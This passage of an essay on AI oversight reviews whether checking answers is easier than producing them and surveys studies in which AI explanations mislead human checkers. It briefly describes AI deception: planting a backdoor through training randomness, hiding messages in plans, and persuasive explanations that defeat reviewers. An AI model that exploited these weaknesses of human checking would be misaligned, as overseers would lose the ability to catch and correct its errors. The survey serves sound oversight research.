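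Most of Leike's evidence comes from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers can judge their staff without redoing all the work. He also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

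That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 63% of the time. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, for example if they both admire a fashionable method that doesn't work. Leike grants that it is debatable whether NeurIPS papers advance human knowledge, and he limits his claim to getting a paper accepted.

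He also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is yours. Buyers can't easily evaluate nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and many products don't contain what their labels list. An overseer without the right tools may be in the same position as those buyers.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues against the general principle that checking an answer is easier than finding one. He argues that people get this intuition from NP problems, which are by definition problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they can't show that the principle holds in general. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one in a line, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program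 halts.

#### Can the checker demand a certificate?

Several replies to Wentworth object that he left out the proof. They argue that verifying means checking support that the generator supplies, and that a programmer can be required to show that a program halts. If the proof is missing or too hard to follow, the checker sends the program back. Another example in the replies is the product of two large primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but establishing from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is very hard. The difficulty mostly disappears if the person who did the multiplication also provides the two primes.

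Developers can sometimes restrict the form of an answer too. One commenter points out that most websites don't let users post raw HTML, because it is hard to verify that it is harmless. These sites instead offer a simpler format in which harmful content is much easier to rule out.

I think these replies show that the halting example fails as an argument against delegation, since the customer can refuse work that arrives without usable support. But they don't show that every correct answer has support that a given overseer can follow. A more formal reply is that checking can never be harder than solving for a fixed yes-or-no problem, because the checker could ignore the proof and run the solver's method. This is true in theory, but the reply has the same weakness, because an overseer weaker than the system can't run the system's method.

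#### Finding a flaw and ruling out flaws

In a talk called *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes a language model that writes a whole code base. People would struggle to find all the subtle bugs, but if a second model pointed one out, they could confirm it far more easily than find it themselves. A commenter replying to Wentworth makes the same argument about security holes. After looking at entries to a contest for C programs that conceal malicious behaviour, the commenter thought lay people could quickly recognise the trick once someone had explained it.

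Another commenter asks what happens after the bug is fixed. The model points out the next problem and the programmer fixes that too, but nobody ever learns that the code is safe. The model can prove that code has a flaw by pointing to it, but there is usually no similarly short proof that code has no flaws, which is what someone deciding whether to approve it needs to know. The same applies to showing that a plan contains no hidden message, or that a series of actions isn't the first half of something harmful.

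How serious this is depends on how many flaws the overseer can safely miss. One person on Wentworth's side argued that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. Someone else responded that hardly anyone would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, and that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching mistakes. That seems right for routine work, where a developer can catch a fair share of errors and improve the system over time. It is much less reassuring when one missed flaw could do irreversible damage.

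Leike's caveats come close to Wentworth's position. He expects deliberately deceptive work to be much harder to evaluate than honest work. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this attack would miss it. He also worries about code that might be dangerous to run, because reviewers would have to judge it by reading alone, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier.

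An answer can also be easier to check than to find without being easy to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, believes verifying solutions is generally easy in some sense, which goes further than the usual claim that verifying is easier than finding. A proof that takes 10,000 hours to find and 500 hours to check has a large generator–verifier gap, but someone with only an afternoon still can't check it.

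### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that checking is easier than solving for some tasks but not all. Sudoku puzzles are far easier to check than to solve, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli is easy to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

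Wei's main claim is about what AI will learn. His "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Solutions can be ranked, not merely passed or failed.

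Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His law is a rule of thumb, and "proportional" shouldn't be taken literally, since he offers no scale for measuring either quantity. His conditions for easy verification are conditions for automatic checking, because no person can check thousands of solutions at a few seconds each. If Wei is right, AI will improve fastest where people are least needed as checkers, and human overseers will be left with work that is slow, disputed or noisy to check.

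A task can also be easy to verify in one respect and hard in another. Wei says any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can tell whether photographs load, but not whether the site leaks private messages. Training on the easy check would produce a site that looks as if it works but could still leak messages.

The fourth property, a close match between the check and real quality, becomes more important as a system tries more candidates. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested this with tiny computer programs made from six operations, generating up to 2,048 candidates for each task and keeping the one that a checker scored highest. When the checker ran the programs, the chosen program's quality rose from 0.08 with a single candidate to 0.83 with 2,048, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the checker was a simple learned model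 that looked only at which operations appeared and in what order, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10. With a larger set of possible programs, quality under the learned checker levelled off instead of falling.

In that comparison, choosing from more candidates made the winner more likely to be one the checker had overrated, even though nothing was trying to deceive the checker. Wentworth's side of the dispute emphasises adversaries, but a flawed check can fail badly without one.

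Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a difficult competition problem, and with a thorough set of tests, they can check a program without reading it. Someone still has to do the work of writing the key or the tests correctly.

### Measuring the gap in language models

Researchers have recently measured whether language models check answers better than they produce them. In *Hard2Verify*, a study of written mathematical proofs, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 80 recent competition problems to three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They hired mathematicians to mark every step of 200 solutions. Of the 1,860 steps, 58% were right. A step counted as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or left something important unjustified.

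Pandit and colleagues had each model check its own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. They conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving and that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the system it checks.

The comparison gives little reason for optimism. A model that approved every step without reading it would agree with the mathematicians on exactly the correct steps, so its checking score would equal its solving score. A checking score above the solving score therefore shows only that the model did better than approving everything, which is a low standard for an overseer.

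Pandit and colleagues found that models' ability to check steps roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems. The paper reports two kinds of average of how often each model approved right steps and rejected wrong ones, from which the separate rates can be calculated. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught about 79% of wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 caught about 44%, and Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, caught about 10%. All three approved at least 88% of the right steps. Pandit and colleagues suggest that some ability to solve problems may be necessary for checking. This fits the condition that listeners must know enough to recognise a solution, and it counts against using a much weaker judge.

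The missed errors were often gaps in an argument. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and another model approved the step without mentioning the gap. Reasoning for longer helped some checkers. It raised the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B from 60 to 71 on a measure that penalises one-sided judgements, while taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts made almost no difference.

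Pandit and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution would be hard to verify. An AI-found proof now exists in a form that a computer can check line by line, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). How hard an answer is to check therefore depends on how it is written as well as on the problem.

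#### Recognising a fact

Checking a fact is different because there may be no reasoning to follow. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish the factual gap, between recalling a fact and recognising it, from the computational gap in NP problems. They also describe an aesthetic gap, since people can recognise great writing they couldn't produce.

To see how the factual gap arises, the researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise each fact before they could state it. When training moved on to unrelated material, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly. When the researchers replaced a fact with an updated version, the models gave the new answer if asked for it but still accepted the old one as correct. The models were good at telling familiar answers from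 unfamiliar ones, but a familiar answer could be out of date.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 could give the final score half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose two friends disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model's judgements of the two scores are independent, it will accept only the right score in 0.80 × 0.88 = 70% of disputes, and only the wrong one in 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4%. In the rest, it will accept both or neither.

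This is useful, but the model is relying on its memory and has no certificate to check. For events with very little coverage, it could neither recall nor recognise the answer, and longer reasoning did not meaningfully improve its overall accuracy at either. Plausible wrong answers are also harder to reject. For example, "London" is harder to reject than "Banana" as the capital of France. When the researchers asked about weekly music charts, models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than a song chosen at random from the top ten. A capable system's mistakes are likely to be plausible ones.

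#### Judging one item and writing the whole key

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, looked at the preparation that Wei recommends. They gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked them either to judge separately whether each word fit the rule or to list all the words that did. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model includes wrong words or leaves out right ones. The largest model in the main comparison, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing. The smallest, with 3 billion, scored 0.60 and 0.26.

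Much of this large apparent generator–verifier gap came from making the models answer in one go. When the same models wrote a short program to apply the rule, they scored about 0.99, higher than when they judged the words. GPT-5.1's gap fell from 0.26 to 0.01 when it could reason before answering.

The gap was harder to close when models wrote tests for computer programs. Among the main family of models, the tests rejected at least 94% of wrong programs but accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones. Usually the model had chosen a sensible input but worked out the wrong expected output. Chen and colleagues could filter out most of the bad tests by discarding any set that rejected a program already known to be correct. Few sets survived, but the researchers recovered many more by using the correct program to fill in the expected outputs. As they acknowledge, this requires a correct program,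 and in real work there may not be one.

They also planted errors in answer keys and asked models to review them. The models noticed added wrong items six or seven times as often as removed right items. After allowing for false alarms on keys with no errors, the difference was smaller, at about 30 percentage points for added items against 9 for removed ones. A reviewer can look at an added item and challenge it, but to notice a missing one, they have to think of it themselves. Confirming that code has no flaws is difficult for the same reason.

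### Why people may differ from models

These studies mostly compare how well a model checks answers with how well the same model, or a similar one, produces them. For oversight, the relevant comparison is between what the system can produce and what a person can check. *Hard2Verify* gives a rough idea of that gap. People spent more than 500 hours marking 200 solutions, or over two and a half hours each, including several rounds of review. Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most about 15 minutes to write a solution. The mathematicians may well have found checking easier than solving the problems themselves, but it still took them about ten times as long as the AI took to write a solution.

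The factual gap may not carry over to people either. GPT 5.4 had probably seen the basketball scores in training, so it could recognise them. A person who never followed basketball would have to look the score up, and would then be relying on the source instead of recognising the answer. The word-list gap is probably larger than it would be for people, since anyone with a pencil can go through 15 words and tick the ones that fit.

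Unlike the models in these tests, people can run an experiment, consult a colleague or insist that the system rewrite its answer. But they get tired, and the maze experiments suggest that they skip checks that don't seem worth the effort. A model's score on a set of proofs is weak evidence about whether a mathematician would still be reading closely at the hundredth proof.

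## Do explanations help when the truth is not visible in the input?

The answers to most questions, unlike the way out of a maze, can't be checked from the input alone. A fact-checker has to look things up, and a doctor judging a diagnosis has to draw on years of training. In several studies of such tasks, AI help still made people more accurate, but mostly on cases where the AI was right. It rarely helped them notice the AI's mistakes, and lay people who read the AI's written reasoning noticed fewer of them.

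### Fact-checking with and without the AI's opinion

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to fact-check 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking had already judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth. The researchers recruited non-expert participants from Prolific, a site where people do paid research tasks, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking.

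The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, copies relevant quotations, explains what they imply about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with this answer.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and individual raters were right about 75.1%. A majority vote among several raters scored 80.6%, which is still well below the AI. However, the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the other 1,638, where it was right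 about 92.4% of the time:

(1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 71.3%) / 1,918 = 89.3%.

This is better than either the people or the AI alone. As with the photograph classifiers, the gain did not depend on explanations. The figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

They then tested whether the AI could also help people with the uncertain sentences. They compared nine forms of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table shows how accurate individual raters in three of the groups were on the 280 sentences.

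| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences.)

Only search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but they reduced accuracy so much when it was wrong that the two effects nearly cancelled out. A verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance, even though raters could see that the AI's confidence in all of these sentences was low. A verdict alone caused no statistically significant harm, although the result was close to the usual threshold.

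A likely reason is that a person who reads a quotation still has to decide what it implies. The AI may have found the right web page and misread it, and a rater who sees only the page can reach a better conclusion. If the AI also supplies its interpretation, a rater can adopt its mistake without interpreting the page themselves. The AI's selection of quotations seemed useful, since people who saw only the raw search results were no more accurate than people with no help.

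Every form of help increased the time people spent on each sentence. Quotations added more time than most, perhaps because people followed the links. The maze path helped by saving effort, but the best form of support here seems to have led people to check more.

The quotations also did little to help people with the sentences the AI got wrong. Accuracy on those rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing the path in hard mazes helped much more, but the comparison isn't exact, because raters who saw only quotations never learned the AI's verdict. The closest match to the maze would be to show raters the AI's verdict and the quotations, with no other explanation, but no group saw that combination.

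#### The best display depends on how often the AI is right

When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts as well as its quotations, their ratings were about 7 points more accurate if the AI was right and about 19 points less accurate if it was wrong, compared with seeing quotations alone. If those rates held elsewhere, adding the reasoning and verdicts would improve accuracy overall whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. On the uncertain sentences it was right only 60.5% of the time, so people did better with quotations alone. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers choosing a form of help must consider which cases will reach the people using it.

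However, the fuller display's gain on easy cases is worth little for oversight, because it comes from people copying an AI that is usually right.

### Why the help faded with practice

The researchers ran the quotation version again with 264 people to get enough ratings per sentence to combine quotations with majority voting. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole split from 89.3% to 91.3%.

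Part of that gain probably came from practice. The 89.3% figure came from ratings in the first round, when the task was new, but people from all earlier rounds could join the later experiment. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this, and their final round suggests the effect was large. By then, individuals working without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Splitting the work with these practised raters gave almost the same accuracy without help (90.3%) as with quotations (90.5%).

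Practised raters had presumably learned to find good sources themselves, so the sources the AI selected helped them little. But practice did not stop the AI's opinion from making them less accurate. On the uncertain sentences, those who saw its reasoning, verdicts and confidence were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for those who saw nothing from the AI.

Paying people a bonus for accuracy did not solve the problem either. In a separate test, the researchers doubled people's hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus made unaided raters somewhat more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on it too much. Larger bonuses had worked in the maze experiments, but a fact-checker who tries harder may still find the AI's argument convincing.

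### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar pattern with 80 online workers. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written to be deceptively hard to check against Wikipedia. Some participants saw ten Wikipedia passages, while others saw a short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from the same passages. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

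| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw the explanation did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

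Although the explanation was quick to read, verifying it took longer. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history, with 2,326 wins. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to defend the claim, it wrote that Wikipedia ranks him third. When they asked it to refute the claim, it wrote, correctly, that Wikipedia ranks him fifth. Someone who has only the two explanations can't tell which ranking is real, but could quickly find out by checking the Wikipedia article.

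When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then listed facts that showed it was true. People can spot such contradictions without knowing the subject, but they are a poor basis for overseeing a more capable system. GPT-3.5 is very weak by 2026 standards, and a better model would contradict itself less often.

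Showing people explanations for both sides reduced overreliance, but they then had to choose between two plausible explanations, and they became less accurate when ChatGPT's original verdict was right. Most chose by judging which side sounded stronger or whether both sides ended up agreeing. Showing both explanations worked no better than showing the passages.

Showing people the passages alongside the explanation didn't clearly help either. They spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read the passages, but when ChatGPT was wrong they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. With 16 people in each group, this difference may be partly chance, but it is a reason not to assume that citations make an argument safe to rely on.

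### Evidence and argument

Both experiments compared evidence with arguments as support for an AI's answer. Evidence is material that a checker can confirm at a source the AI doesn't control, such as a quotation from a published article or a laboratory result. An argument is the AI's own account of why the answer follows. An explanation often contains both, and people may then trust the argument because it includes quotations, without checking that the quotations support it.

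Jain and colleagues automated one part of the checking with a program that confirmed every quotation matched the web page word for word. No equally simple program could confirm that a paragraph of reasoning is sound. A reader who can't test the reasoning has to trust, in practice, the system that wrote it.

Genuine evidence can still mislead. The researchers warned raters that a quotation might be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant" even though it was certainly on the page. Si and colleagues' search retrieved every sentence needed to judge a claim only 81.5% of the time, and people were less accurate when something was missing. One participant, asked whether the Bee Gees had toured eleven times, saw passages mentioning a couple of tours and wrongly guessed that the claim was true.

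Confirming a quotation therefore doesn't prove an answer correct in the way that confirming a legal path proves a maze can be solved. The person checking still has to judge whether the source is reliable, whether the quotation answers the question and whether another source contradicts it. The last is especially hard because it requires noticing something that is missing.

In both experiments, the AI was trying to be accurate, or at least nobody had trained it to persuade people. A system that benefited when people accepted its answers could choose genuine quotations from only one side of a dispute, and written arguments would give it even more freedom to mislead. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues) found that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest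 ones did. The figures from the two experiments may therefore understate how much an AI's arguments can mislead people.

An explanation can still be useful to someone who can test it. A doctor who reads that an X-ray shows fluid at the base of the left lung can look there, while a patient can only decide whether to believe it. If expertise makes checking possible, explanations should help professionals more than lay people.

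### Clinicians and a biased AI

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians could use explanations to recognise a bad AI. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

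Each clinician first worked on two cases alone, then on six more with an AI's predictions. For three of these six, the predictions came from an ordinary model, and for the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

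Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the lost points, with a 95% interval from a further loss of 2.7 to a recovery of 7.2. Even if they had recovered 7.2 points, the clinicians would have been less accurate than without the AI.

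The flaw was visible in the heat maps. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that highlighted bone density, a sign of age, and left the lungs mostly unmarked. A clinician who understood this could have ignored the prediction and relied on their own judgement. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, says the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Knowing that pneumonia affects the lungs is evidently not enough if the clinician can't read a heat map or doesn't stop to look at it.

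These results test heat maps fairly but are weak evidence about explanations that are easy to verify, because a heat map can't show whether the patient has pneumonia. The ground truth is also less certain than in a maze. No single test can determine why a patient can't breathe, and a patient can have more than one of the three conditions, so the reference diagnosis depends partly on clinical judgement.

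### Newer trials with doctors

A skin disease study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared lay people with doctors. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Orson Xu led the study, which had nearly 800 participants, including primary care physicians. All participants saw photographs of skin conditions with an AI's prediction, and some also saw similar images, a heat map or an explanation written by a language model.

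DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and reduced it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong. Wrong predictions with no explanation reduced it by 14.6%. The explanations also made lay people more confident in wrong answers. The fact-checking experiments showed the same pattern, but in this task participants could see the photograph and most didn't know what to look for.

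The doctors were much harder to mislead, but there is no sign that the explanations made their diagnoses more accurate. The doctors improved by 17.7% with written explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy. This could be valuable in a clinic, where a doctor who knows they are unsure can order another test.

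Two other studies of medical images have conflicting results on whether explanations help specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of earlier research, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The last increase was not significant, and because the heat maps always came last, it could have come from looking at the scans again.

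*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a more favourable result. The researchers gave 101 radiologists cases with images and text, along with a diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate. They may have checked its steps against the images, as specialists should be able to do. But their average accuracy would also have risen if the reasoning had merely persuaded them to follow a model that was usually right, so the average can't show which happened. Another study of physicians, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), found both a benefit and a risk.

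### Screening ideas with no certain answer

In many professional decisions, nobody knows the right answer at the time. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied 228 people who made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 real proposals for MIT Solve, which supports projects with a social purpose. Some screeners worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to accept or reject each proposal, and some saw both the recommendation and the AI's written reasons for it.

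Screeners with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendations, and the effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. Screeners who saw the AI's written reasons followed it more often than those who saw only the recommendation, but their decisions were no better. The reasons may also have led them to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

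The published accounts differ on how useful the AI was. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI help made better decisions than people working alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a later version in which the AI's recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The later version attributes this to fewer "productive overrides", where a person correctly rejects bad advice, and describes the AI's reasons as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

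Of the experiments with a measure of quality, this one has the weakest ground truth. The researchers compared the screeners' choices with the opinions of an independent expert panel, which could be wrong about which ideas will succeed. The result is therefore good evidence that written reasons increase agreement with an AI, but weaker evidence that they make decisions worse. The experiment is also only partly a study of experts. Wright calls all 228 participants experienced evaluators, but an earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), describes 72 of them as experts and 156 as community screeners.

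### Do experts check more, or just know more?

Expertise could protect people from a wrong AI in two ways. An expert might examine more carefully the support the AI gives for its answer and find the flaw, or might already have a good idea of the answer and notice that the AI disagrees. The expert's own answer becomes less useful as AI systems become more capable relative to the expert, but the ability to check the support a system gives could remain useful for longer.

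Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. Doctors looking at skin photographs resisted wrong advice that misled lay people, but written explanations did not make their diagnoses more accurate than a prediction alone. As the practised fact-checkers got better at working alone, the quotations stopped helping them. The radiologists are the main exception, but their result doesn't show whether the explanations helped them check the AI's advice or persuaded them to accept it.

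Few studies have measured checking directly. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they used an AI tool for planning nurses' shifts. When the tool gave explanations, people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. They liked having explanations, but they accepted about as much advice as before and were no more confident in their decisions. The study can't show whether those decisions got worse, but it does show that an explanation can draw attention away from what a person needs to check.

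None of these trials gave professionals what helped inexperienced fact-checkers most, which was evidence they could confirm at its source, presented without the AI's opinion. For example, a lawyer could receive the relevant passages of a judgment, or a doctor the test results relevant to a diagnosis. Professionals would be better than lay people at judging whether such evidence was sufficient, but they might also have found it without help.

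## Can people judge a system that knows more than they do?

People can often judge a system that knows more than they do if they lack only a text that the system can quote to them. They do much worse when they can look everything up but lack the skill to interpret it. Several of the best-known experiments on human oversight only withheld a text from the judges, so their headline figures are weaker evidence about highly capable systems than they seem.

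### Putting a model between lay people and experts

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, the design in which experts assess how well non-experts have supervised a model. As an example, Bowman and colleagues describe a language model that has learned more medical research than any one clinician, along with plenty that is outdated or false. Non-clinicians try to get reliable medical advice from it without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Clinicians then assess the advice, and if it is poor, the non-clinicians try another method.

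Researchers want a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to check the answers once models outperform the best experts. For the same reason, sandwiching can only measure how well people cope with a gap between their own knowledge and that of experts. Researchers have to assume that the same method would work on a gap between experts and a stronger system.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Their participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, which range from school to professional level. Another answered reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words. This second group had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story, but the model had the full text. Every question in both sets had four options.

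| | Exam questions | Stories with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model asked to reason first, best of 20 attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, participants working with the model did better than either the participants or the model alone, a result called complementary performance. Participants said they learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked it about each answer option separately, restarting the chat each time to see whether its responses were consistent.

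The study had only five people per task, and the researchers left one person out of each group. Those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the average participant did with the model, so they had little to gain from it. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible for anyone overseeing a superhuman system. When the four remaining people's combined vote on an exam question had the highest possible confidence rating, it was still wrong 19% of the time.

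### Did people check the model or defer to it?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined the transcripts of these conversations in *Confirmation bias*. On the exam questions, people who got the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, and people who got a wrong one had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the model exposed its mistakes, longer conversations should have led to more right answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often just answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer if they didn't.

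A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could explain. Someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 0.57,

which is what participants scored alone. If they accepted the model's answer to everything they didn't know, and the model was right 57% of the time, they would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75.

The participants with the model scored 75.4%, so they could have made the whole gain without noticing any of the model's mistakes. The calculation is somewhat generous, because it assumes the model does as well on the questions people can't answer as on the others.

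The strategy's gain over the model is the share of answers that people know multiplied by the model's error rate, which is about 18 percentage points here (0.43 × 0.43). With a model that is right 95% of the time, the gain would be about two points. It would be zero if the model correctly answered every question that people know the answer to.

The transcripts don't prove that people worked this way. People probably talk longer about harder questions, so longer conversations would end in wrong answers more often even if the questioning helped. A shorter version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), says only that the strategy "likely contributed" to the results.

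It also can't explain the results on the stories, since participants hadn't read them and so didn't know the answers. The length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy on these questions. Participants described asking the model for a quotation and then finding it in the text. Even the model's paraphrases often included a distinctive word, such as "Jupiter", that they could search for. The model helped them find the right passage, which they could then read as well as anyone. They found it less helpful on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was.

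### Questions that people can't answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues next chose questions that few participants could answer alone, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In their first experiment, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions, one from each subject, after chatting with GPT-3.5. The participants knew that the model was right most of the time, and it answered three of the four correctly. The researchers taught them the questioning strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful, but did not let them search the web. Half first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

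Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant.

In an exploratory analysis, reading the arguments for both sides did seem to make people more accurate on questions the model got wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss on questions it got right. Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar benefit with weak AI judges, but in their tests the judges became less accurate when the stronger model was right. The human result is encouraging, but each person saw only one question that the model got wrong.

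Even counting the people who read both arguments, participants overcame a wrong answer in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%, which is worse than flipping a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40, the person had noticed it contradicting itself or had combined its replies to work out the answer. As in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people relied partly on contradictions, which a deceptive model might avoid.

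#### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The second experiment gave people more time, better pay and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 per question. Participants recorded a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

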